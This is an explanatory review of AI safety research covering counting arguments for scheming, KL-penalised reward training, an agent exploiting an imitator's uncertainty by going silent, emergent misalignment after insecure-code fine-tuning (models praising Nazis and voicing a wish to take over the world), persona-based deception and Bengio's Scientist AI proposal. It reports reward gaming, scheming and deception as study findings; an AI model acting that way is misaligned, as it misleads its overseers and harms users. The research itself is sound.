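Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and nearly every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong. Yet the network learned to solve new problems. Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them.

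Belrose and Pope reject the simplicity version for a similar reason. A network that memorised its training examples could do something extremely simple on every other input, such as always giving the same answer, but networks usually don't learn this. If "simple" only means having a short description in a language that gives likely goals short descriptions, calling a goal simple just repeats that it is likely. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

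Defenders of the counting argument answer that we should count weight settings, not functions. Suppose one intended function and 999 unintended ones fit the training data. If we count functions, the intended one has a probability of 0.1%. But if 4,000 weight settings produce the intended function and only one produces each of the others, its probability is 80%. If 100 settings produce each of the others instead, its probability is about 4%. Counting settings is consistent with networks learning to add, so the addition example does not refute this version of the argument. But the probability now depends almost entirely on how many settings produce each function, which we cannot work out by listing goals.

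*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the ambiguity of "a random goal" to Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle depends on how the chord is chosen. The probability is a third if we choose the chord's two ends at random, a half if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and a quarter if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

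A commenter on that post objected that human-friendly goals would be rare under almost any sampling method unless somebody built very specific information into it. The post's author replied that selection can supply such information. Very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution has made legs common. We do not know how hard it is to make friendliness similarly common through training.

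The CoinRun agents provide some evidence that training can pick out the intended goal. They learned to seek the coin once the researchers moved it in only about 2% of the training levels, even though countless strange goals would also have fitted those levels. Defenders of the counting argument reply that CoinRun agents were incapable of scheming. A capable schemer could work out what its trainers wanted and do well in every level, whatever its real goal, so adding levels would not remove it.

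The kind of simplicity a network favours also matters. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) criticises attempts to link the prior of random networks to Solomonoff's, a theoretical ideal that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter computer programs. Any predictor favours hypotheses that are short in some description language, so saying that a network favours simplicity tells us little unless we specify the language. For example, "copy the input" is a very short program, but a standard fully connected network that learns to copy binary numbers from odd examples alone will not reliably copy even ones, because all odd numbers end in 1 in binary and the network never sees the last digit change.

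Mingard and colleagues measured a prior over answers to 100 images. To apply their result to scheming, we would need to know how many weight settings produce schemers and how many produce non-schemers, among networks that do equally well in training. We would also have to decide which functions count as pursuing which goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same behaviour fits many goals. The counting argument is a good reason not to assume that training will produce the intended goal by default. But without knowing how many weight settings produce each kind of network, we can't infer a high probability of scheming from the argument, or one as low as 0.1% from its failure.

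### Reward in the place of evidence

The second claim concerns how developers train a language model after pretraining. They often start by training a reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for departing from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the penalty turns this training into Bayesian inference.

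Without the penalty, the best policy would always produce whichever response had the highest reward, even if many others were nearly as good. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has the same form as the "risk" in active inference. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of response y, and π(y) is the new one, training tries to maximise:

expected reward − β × the sum over responses of π(y) × ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

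The number β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. At the optimum, this cannot improve the total, so the rate at which the total changes with π(y) must be the same for every response:

r(y) − β × ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] − β = constant

Here r(y) is the reward. Rearranging gives ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β, plus a constant. Taking exponentials of both sides then gives the optimal policy:

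π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation and describes the result as the starting model exponentially tilted by the reward. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood.

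Suppose a model asked to review a poem flatters the poet 10% of the time and gives honest criticism 90% of the time, so the prior odds of flattery are 1 to 9. A reward of 1 for flattery and 0 for honest criticism multiplies those odds by exp(1/β).

| β | Factor multiplying the odds of flattery | Flattery at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 86% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | over 99.9% |

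When β is 0.5, the optimal policy scores about 0.25 once we subtract the penalty, compared with 0.10 for the starting model and −0.15 for a model that always flatters. The best policy is therefore a partial change from the starting model.

The reward takes the place of evidence in this update, but it is not evidence about the poem. A positive test at the clinic raises the probability of disease because sick patients test positive more often, whereas the model's rate of flattery rises from 10% to 86% because the developers reward flattery and have chosen a small β. Halving β squares the factor, as a second independent test with the same result would, but adds no information. The 86% is how often the model should flatter under this objective, not its confidence that the poem is good.

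### When the posterior formula is informative

The same formula can describe almost any change to a model. Take any new policy that gives some probability to every response the starting model could produce, and to no others. It is the optimal policy for the reward:

r(y) = β × ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Suppose random damage to the model's weights raised the rate of flattery from 10% to 20%. With β at 0.5, the result matches the "posterior" for a reward that favours flattery by about 0.41. Nobody chose that reward, and we have no reason to think the damaged model pursues it. As with the complete class theorem, an observer can always work out the missing quantity afterwards, which here is the reward.

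An observer who doesn't know the starting model can infer even less. A model that flatters 45% of the time might have started at 10% and received a reward of 1 with β at 0.5, or it might have started at 45% and received no reward. The first two smoke alarms were indistinguishable for the same reason.

The formula becomes informative when we know the starting model, the reward and β before looking at the trained model, because we can then test its predictions. For example, if the starting model's honest reviews are blunt twice as often as they are tactful, and both kinds earn the same reward, the ratio should still be 2 to 1 after training. If the ratio has changed, either training has not reached the optimum or the reward is not what we thought. The formula also implies that a response the starting model could never produce will remain impossible after training.

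Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account does not yet explain why, in experiments, expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula gives the best possible result, but it does not describe how training proceeds or how close it gets to that result.

Developers can also reach this posterior without training the language model. In the poetry example with β at 0.5, they could leave the starting model alone, keep all its flattering reviews, and discard 86.5% of its honest ones at random. Flattery would then make up 45% of the reviews users see, as it does at the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies a more sophisticated version of this idea to language models whose weights the researchers can't access. They run several copies of an agent in parallel, use a second model to predict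 how much reward each will earn, and repeatedly replace poor attempts with copies of good ones. On three tests, including online shopping and simulated science experiments, this beat methods that only changed the prompt. With enough computing power, it also beat a standard form of reinforcement learning.

Filtering a model's responses by reward leaves the underlying model no more inclined to pursue the reward than it was before. A model trained to the same optimum would produce the same responses, so we cannot use the posterior formula to determine whether a goal has formed inside the model. The formula also doesn't cover prompts unlike those in training, where the trained model and the filtered one could behave quite differently.

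### A penalty relative to an imitator

The penalty also serves as a safety measure. If the starting model imitates people who would never do something terrible, a new policy kept close to that model shouldn't do anything terrible either. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this reasoning can fail when the starting model is a Bayesian imitator.

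One problem is that the penalty compares the new policy with the imitator, not with the people. Suppose the people would never take a certain action, but the imitator can't rule this out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A new policy that takes the action once in every 1,000 opportunities matches the imitator perfectly and incurs no penalty, even though its KL divergence from the people's behaviour is infinite. A good imitator gives reasonable probabilities to everything the people do, but it may also give some probability to actions they would never take.

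The main theorem is about situations that have never come up before. It assumes an imitator that uses Solomonoff's prior, and so gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about how people behave. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, then predicts that the person will start pursuing the agent's reward by any means. The variant needs a slightly longer program, to describe the event and the reward-seeking behaviour, but no past observation counts against it because the event has never happened.

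If the extra code takes 20 bits, the imitator must give this sort of switch a probability of at least 2^−20, or about one in a million. An agent that waits for the event and then pursues its reward will incur a total penalty of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps only by making simple new events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. By Bayesian standards, the imitator is right to be uncertain about situations it has never seen, but the agent's reward gives the agent a reason to exploit that uncertainty.

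Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. They trained an agent, starting from Mixtral's predictions, to play a teacher in written conversations with a student played by Mixtral. The agent earned more reward when another model rated the student's replies as more positive. Its total KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a fixed limit in each conversation.

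With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the penalty came in the first few turns, because after several silences Mixtral also predicted silence, so continuing added little to the penalty. With 10 nats, the agent managed to stay silent only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

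With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can switch completely to any behaviour that the starting model would show in at least 1 in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who was talking to them. If they are right, the agent stayed close to the imitator but moved much further from the people being imitated. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a small average penalty per word gives little reassurance.

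The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an exact Bayesian imitator. In the theorem, reward-seeking behaviour is easy to describe because the reward is easy to describe. The experiment did not test that step, since silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to the reward. Cohen and colleagues also say that the systems they used were too weak to show the full failure.

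Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses would give it. Suppose one hypothesis says that a person never takes a risky action and another says that they take it 20% of the time. If the hypotheses are equally likely, a Bayesian imitator gives the risky action a probability of 10%, while the pessimistic one gives it zero. The pessimistic imitator gives the safe alternative 80%, and asks a person for help the other 20% of the time. As long as the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a new policy is never further from the people than from the pessimistic imitator, so the penalty works as intended. But the method requires far too much computation to use as it stands, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it.

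## Fine-tuning that changes a language model's character

A Bayesian imitator like the one Cohen and colleagues studied weighs hypotheses about the people it imitates. Some researchers think something similar happens when developers fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. On this view, the hypotheses are characters, some of them with harmful goals, and each example is evidence about which character the model should simulate. The idea could explain a strange result called emergent misalignment.

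### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each, a user asks for help with a programming task and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that the user didn't ask for and isn't warned about. The fine-tuned model gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and expressed a desire to take over the world, although the training data contained nothing like this.

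The researchers also trained models on nearly the same code, but with the user explaining that the insecure code was for teaching. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The eight were chosen afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, so 6% is probably the fairer figure. Usually, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50.

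In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models for it. They asked each model to complete neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would "end the friendship", while a version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. But only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs, and three others did in one of the two.

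The educational framing also protects less than it first appeared to. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples gave misaligned answers when the test questions included cues from those examples, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, offers an explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting what a person will say next requires some representation of that person. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies users see. On this account, training the model to give a particular response to a prompt should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who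 would respond that way.

Suppose the model initially gives a probability of 0.01 to a malicious Assistant and 0.99 to a benign one, and a malicious character is 100 times as likely to write insecure code that nobody requested. One such example changes the odds as follows:

posterior odds of malice = 1/99 × 100 = 100/99

The probability of malice rises from 0.01 to about 0.50. If the user had asked for insecure code to use in a class, both characters would be equally likely to write it, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability of malice would stay at 0.01.

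Developers can use this idea to limit the damage from bad training data. In inoculation prompting, they add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. Tan and colleagues found in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment from training on three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

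Another experiment changed what cheating implied about a model's character without changing the prompts. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on their training tasks also became misaligned in other ways. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that this wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers used additional documents to break the link between such cheating and bad behaviour. The Bayesian interpretation is that if decent characters also cheat on these tasks, cheating is no longer evidence of malice.

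There is some evidence that models contain representations of character that affect their answers. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that occurs when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern increases misalignment, and weakening it reduces misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models. When they strengthened a single pattern in an aligned model, up to 62% of its answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Weakening one in a misaligned model could reduce the rate to about 1%.

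Models may also revise a character within a single prompt, as in the Bayesian accounts of in-context learning. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes models reading text written in another role. With an ordinary prompt, a model at first gives this text a low probability, but its predictions improve as it reads more. A model whose prompt names the role predicts the text well from the start. The paper calls its Bayesian interpretation speculative. The model's weights also do not change, so the result does not show that fine-tuning works the same way.

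### Thousands of examples and a partial effect

Taken literally, the Bayesian calculation predicts far too large an effect. The table continues it with the same numbers, treating the examples as independent.

| Examples | Probability of malice if nobody requested the flaws | Probability of malice if the user requested them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 99% | 1% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 1% |

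After 6,000 unrequested examples, the odds would be about 10^11,998 to 1 in favor of the Assistant being malicious. If a malicious Assistant gave misaligned answers to everything, nearly all of GPT-4o's answers should have been misaligned, but only 6% or 20% were.

A defender of the literal reading could reply that the examples cannot distinguish between some of the characters who might have written them. Suppose there is also a careless Assistant, with a prior probability of 0.04, who writes insecure code as often as the malicious one but is otherwise harmless. More examples will rule out the competent, benign Assistant, but the odds of malicious to careless will stay at 1 to 4, so the probability of malice will settle at 20%.

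This matches the rate on the eight selected questions, but only because we chose a prior of 0.04 to fit it. Long conversations would be a better test. A model that spread its probability over several characters should settle on one after a few replies, much as a model trained on coins that always land the same way predicts the rest with certainty after one flip, whereas a model that had learned to misbehave at random a fifth of the time would keep switching. The published rates come from separate answers to single questions, so they can't distinguish these cases.

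A malicious character might also behave well most of the time. Someone who sabotages code could still give good advice about boredom. In one model that Nadaf tested, the misalignment rate ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others, which is consistent with this. But if malicious characters do behave this way, the percentage of misaligned answers does not measure the model's posterior probability of malice.

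Alternatively, training may give each example much less weight than Bayes' rule would. If it took 1,000 examples to have the effect of one full observation, the probability of malice would be 9% after 500 examples, 50% after 1,000 and 99% after 2,000. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant broad misalignment after 1,024 examples, but did with further training. The lower weight would also explain why a much lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, removed 76.5% of GPT-4o's misalignment.

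However, DeepSeek-V3.1 had already learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task by that point. If a malicious character had caused the insecure code, the two should have appeared together, so the model must have first learned to write insecure code in some other way.

Discounting the evidence also doesn't explain why it matters which part of the network changes. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained models to give unsafe medical advice and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on other subjects. They converted each rate to a position on a bell curve, so that going from 50% to 84% is a move of one standard deviation. When the converted rates for each pair of subjects were plotted against each other, the points lay close to a straight line, which was similar across five models and many training settings.

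Training only certain layers could change the slope. For unsafe advice about home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If both rates started at 50%, raising the medical rate to 84% would raise the home-repair rate to about 74% in the first case and 64% in the second. In both cases the model saw the same examples and learned to give the same amount of unsafe medical advice, so a Bayesian would draw the same conclusion about the Assistant's character.

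The most promising reply is that the model infers how the Assistant behaves in a particular context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25%. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

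A Bayesian with these training examples could reasonably conclude that the Assistant is dangerous only around code or fish. But some of the triggers are harder to explain this way. After inoculation prompting, models could misbehave when given an instruction that resembled the inoculation prompt in form, even if it meant the opposite.

Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is just Bayesian conditioning. The likelihood ratio seems fairly good for predicting which way an example will push the Assistant's character, but poor for predicting how far.

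### Inference or accumulation

In July 2026, Nadaf tried to test the evidence-based explanation, or inference account, against a simpler accumulation account. In the first, bad examples lead the model to revise a general representation of who is writing, which it uses on every subject. In the second, training changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour.

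The experiments used one model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model identical responses after two different descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. Since the responses were the same, differences in the model's activations had to come from the description. For each of four areas (code, medicine, finance and sport), Nadaf extracted the main directions of difference, which define a "persona subspace", a small part of the space of possible activations. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

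Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing this subspace from its activations at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, and the rate rose steadily with the amount added.

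These results are good evidence that broad misalignment in this model depends on a representation that existed before the harmful training, but weaker evidence that training works like inference. An internal variable that controls how reckless a speaker is would produce the same results, and training could change that variable without any updating on evidence.

Removing the subspace also eliminated the behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The model's score for giving harmful advice in its training subject fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The procedure may have prevented the model from portraying any bad character, and Nadaf did not run the tests that could rule this out. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after training, misalignment fell by about a third, so the subspace does not account for everything the model learned.

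Nadaf tested the inference account more directly by comparing insecure code with the same code framed as educational. The test calculated how the first training step on each version would change the probabilities of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The insecure version pushed harder towards those answers, as the inference account predicts, but the difference was only about 7% of the push the two versions shared. Adjusted for step size, the push from ordinary harmless conversation was stronger than either.

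The difference did not appear in the answers the fine-tuned models wrote. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. If anything, this is the reverse of the original result. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently only in much larger models, so this model may be too small to show it. In that case, we can't learn from this experiment why the framing matters in larger models.

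Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of harmful advice over four subjects instead of one. On the inference account, this should be more damaging, because someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be malicious than someone who gives it only about money. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions became more probable than the separate effects of the four subjects would predict, but the result reversed when the measure also included changes in the probabilities of good answers. Models trained on four subjects gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

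### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that we can predict the spread of misalignment without referring to characters. They measured how far each test question was from the average training prompt, using the models' activations before fine-tuning. After harmful fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer questions. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A correlation of −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell with distance.

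If fine-tuning simply switched the model to an evil character, telling the original model to act evil should produce the same pattern. It did not, as the correlation averaged −0.08 across four models, with individual models ranging from −0.66 to +0.69. This is evidence against a simple switch, but it doesn't show that instructed characters never produce the pattern.

The format of the training data mattered too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions and insecure code as requests for advice, keeping the content the same. Such changes reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, though bad medical advice seems equally good evidence of malice in either format. Response length can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found that a few good examples could erase misalignment almost immediately, but then traced most of this effect to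 differences in response length.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model only learns what sort of person would write its training data. Similarity is also an incomplete explanation, because it predicts where the new behaviour will appear but not what it will be. Datasets of secure and insecure code can contain similar prompts, at similar distances from a question about boredom, yet training on insecure code makes models much more misaligned. The two explanations may be complementary, with the content of the examples suggesting a character and their similarity to a new prompt determining how strongly it appears.

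Li and colleagues also found that models trained on different datasets may become misaligned in different ways. They identified the direction in activation space most associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction instead lowered the rate to 1.3%.

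### One malicious character, several or none

A model that gives harmful answers after fine-tuning may not describe itself as misaligned, though we might expect it to if it had adopted a malicious character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned system at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they also gave many harmful answers.

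Weckauff and colleagues also showed the insecure-code model its own answers, each next to an alternative. The model identified 97% of its harmless answers as its own, but only 14% of its most harmful ones.

A malicious character might lie about itself, so, as with the losing chess player, the same replies fit more than one combination of beliefs and goals. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that training can change harmful behaviour and self-description separately. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the two corresponded to nearly unrelated directions in each model's activations.

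Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models play 100 different people and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o originally chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code, compared with 48% after training on secure code. Answers also became less consistent when the same character was asked the same question again.

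The models trained on insecure code only partly resembled a toxic character. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play such a character, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness, but most of the fine-tuned models still rated both highly. The fine-tuned models also answered factual questions about as well as before, so they had not lost their abilities in general.

Consistency fell by an average of 60% after training on secure code and 75% after training on insecure code, so much of the instability seems to be a side effect of fine-tuning itself. Costa and Vicente accept that a model could shift towards a malicious character and also become worse at portraying characters. If both happen, a single posterior probability of malice would describe only part of the change.

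Another result fits the persona selection model more easily. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the patterns behind misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had derived from them did. A reply in the Assistant's voice is direct evidence about the Assistant, while a story about a villain is weak evidence. But the pairs also differed from the stories in phrasing, which could be the real cause.

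### Whether the goals belong to the character or the model

Unlike the coin-flip network's hypotheses, the hypotheses in this account include goals. But a model that gives a probability of 0.50 to a malicious Assistant is estimating what a character is like. A novelist can be certain that a character is a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Marks and colleagues therefore ask whether all of an AI assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant, or whether some comes from the language model that generates the Assistant's words.

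They describe a range of possible answers. At one end, the language model is like an operating system that runs a simulation. The Assistant may pursue goals within the simulation, but the system running the simulation has none. At the other end, the model is like a "shoggoth", a fictional monster, wearing the Assistant as a mask. It has goals of its own, perhaps very unlike a human's, and could stop playing the Assistant if that served those goals.

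Between these extremes, training might produce a simple mechanism that chooses which character to simulate. For example, a system trained to keep users engaged could learn to try different characters until one holds the user's attention, even if none of the characters cares about engagement.

Marks and colleagues give an example in which such a system deceives people although no character in it lies. A model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could do this by simulating an Alice who lies, or by switching to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's denials would be sincere, so an investigator who looked only for a dishonest character would find nothing wrong.

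The available evidence counts against the strictest operating-system view, in which the model is still purely a predictor. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message in which a user was flipping a coin. The user would ask a harmless question about dice if the coin landed heads, and ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the experiment, it gave higher probabilities to the outcomes the Assistant would prefer, whereas the pretrained model it came from usually gave probabilities close to 50%.

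The coin flip was in the user's message, so the model was not speaking as the Assistant. The model may have acquired preferences of its own that match the Assistant's. It may instead have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything it writes. Marks and colleagues do not think the experiment favours any of these explanations over the others.

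Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect that most of the agency comes from characters. A pretrained model can already simulate people who pursue many different goals, so training can probably adapt one of those characters more easily than it can build a new goal-directed system from nothing. But training can build one from nothing, since networks that began with random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning after pretraining, which creates more opportunity for goals that don't come from a character to form. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the persona selection model becoming less accurate during 2025, when this training expanded substantially, but they consider it plausible that the model will become less accurate.

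## A predictor trained to have no goals: the Scientist AI proposal

Language models may acquire goals by imitating people who have them, or from later training that rewards outcomes. Yoshua Bengio, who launched the Montreal non-profit LawZero in 2025, hopes to avoid both by training a system only to estimate how probable statements are. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described this "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave a formal argument for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The argument is theoretical so far, and according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, researchers were still building the system in November 2026.

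### From sources to a guarded answer

In the first stage of the pipeline, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation, software rewrites the training data so that every record is true. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven results become factual statements. Almost everything else becomes a record of who said it and when. "The Earth is flat" can therefore enter the data only as a claim that a particular website made.

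During training, the system has to treat a claim's truth as uncertain and as one possible reason why somebody made the claim. Suppose a new drug has a 50% chance of being safe. A careful laboratory has a 90% chance of reporting that the drug is safe if it is, and a 10% chance if it isn't, while the manufacturer would advertise it as safe either way. The laboratory's report that the drug is safe should raise the probability of safety to 90%, but the advertisement alone should leave it at 50%. An ordinary language model trained on both texts would learn to write "the drug is safe" in either style.

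In the second stage, developers train a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate the probability of a statement y in a context x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is the rewritten dataset and P₀ is a broad prior, for example one that favours causal world models with short descriptions. The training loss must be zero if the Predictor matches the posterior on every question, and positive otherwise. The Predictor can answer directly or with help from an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to assess. Developers would not start from an existing language model, because all the Predictor's training data must be in the rewritten form.

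In the third stage, ordinary code called the scaffold decides whether to release the answer. The designers define a harmful event H, and the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely H is with and without the release. It withholds the answer if:

log odds of H if released − log odds of H if withheld ≥ α

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user asking whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the log odds of harm with and without an answer would differ by about 3.7. With α set to 0.1, an answer could raise a 1% risk to at most about 1.1%.

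### Consequence-invariant training

A system that can forecast the effects of its own answers could in principle choose answers for their effects. The proposal relies on consequence-invariant training to prevent this. Informally, this means that nothing in training rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of the actual or expected consequences of using its answers. The condition applies to the loss, the rule for updating the weights and the choice of which saved version to keep. Developers could not, for example, release three versions and keep the one that made the fewest errors in use, because a version might make fewer errors by making the world more predictable. They could still record what happened and include it in the data for a later training run.

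Developers can still train the Predictor on questions about consequences. They may penalise it for assigning a 2% probability to a harm when the posterior probability is 10%, but not for giving an answer that led to the harm.

The formal definition of consequence invariance uses shuffles, which swap possible futures while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if each update is exactly as likely as the corresponding update with the futures swapped.

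Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. If the published forecast gives "right" a probability between 25% and 75%, the counter moves right with exactly that probability. Every forecast in this range is correct, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another. A predictor that gave "right" a probability of 75% whenever the counter was below 5, and 25% whenever it was above 5, would be perfectly calibrated and also drive the counter towards 5.

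Swapping left and right leaves the rules of this world unchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat the two directions alike. If it gives "right" a 60% chance at +3, it must give "right" a 40% chance at −3. At 0, it must give each direction a 50% chance. The predictor that drives the counter towards 5 breaks this symmetry because it gives "right" a 75% chance at 0. However, a predictor that always pushes the counter back towards 0 can satisfy the symmetry, so the definition does not exclude every kind of steering.

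Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior is consequence-invariant, but a partly trained network almost certainly is not, because its errors will not be symmetrical. They therefore apply the requirement to the training process instead. They accept that this is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and they have not fully worked out how the formal definition relates to the informal one.

LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the system "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. The July version of the paper uses the more careful phrase "is given no stake", which describes the training. The safety argument still has to establish the press release's claim, which is about the trained network.

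### Forecasts that change what they forecast

LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup accurately. The player could predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly to make the prediction come true. A predictor's forecast can similarly influence the outcome once it is published.

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is low, and a 99% chance if the forecast is high, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast, 5% or 99%, would be correct if published. The expected log loss is 0.20 nats for the low forecast and 0.06 for the high one, so training on accuracy after publication would favour the high forecast, which makes the bank almost certain to fail.

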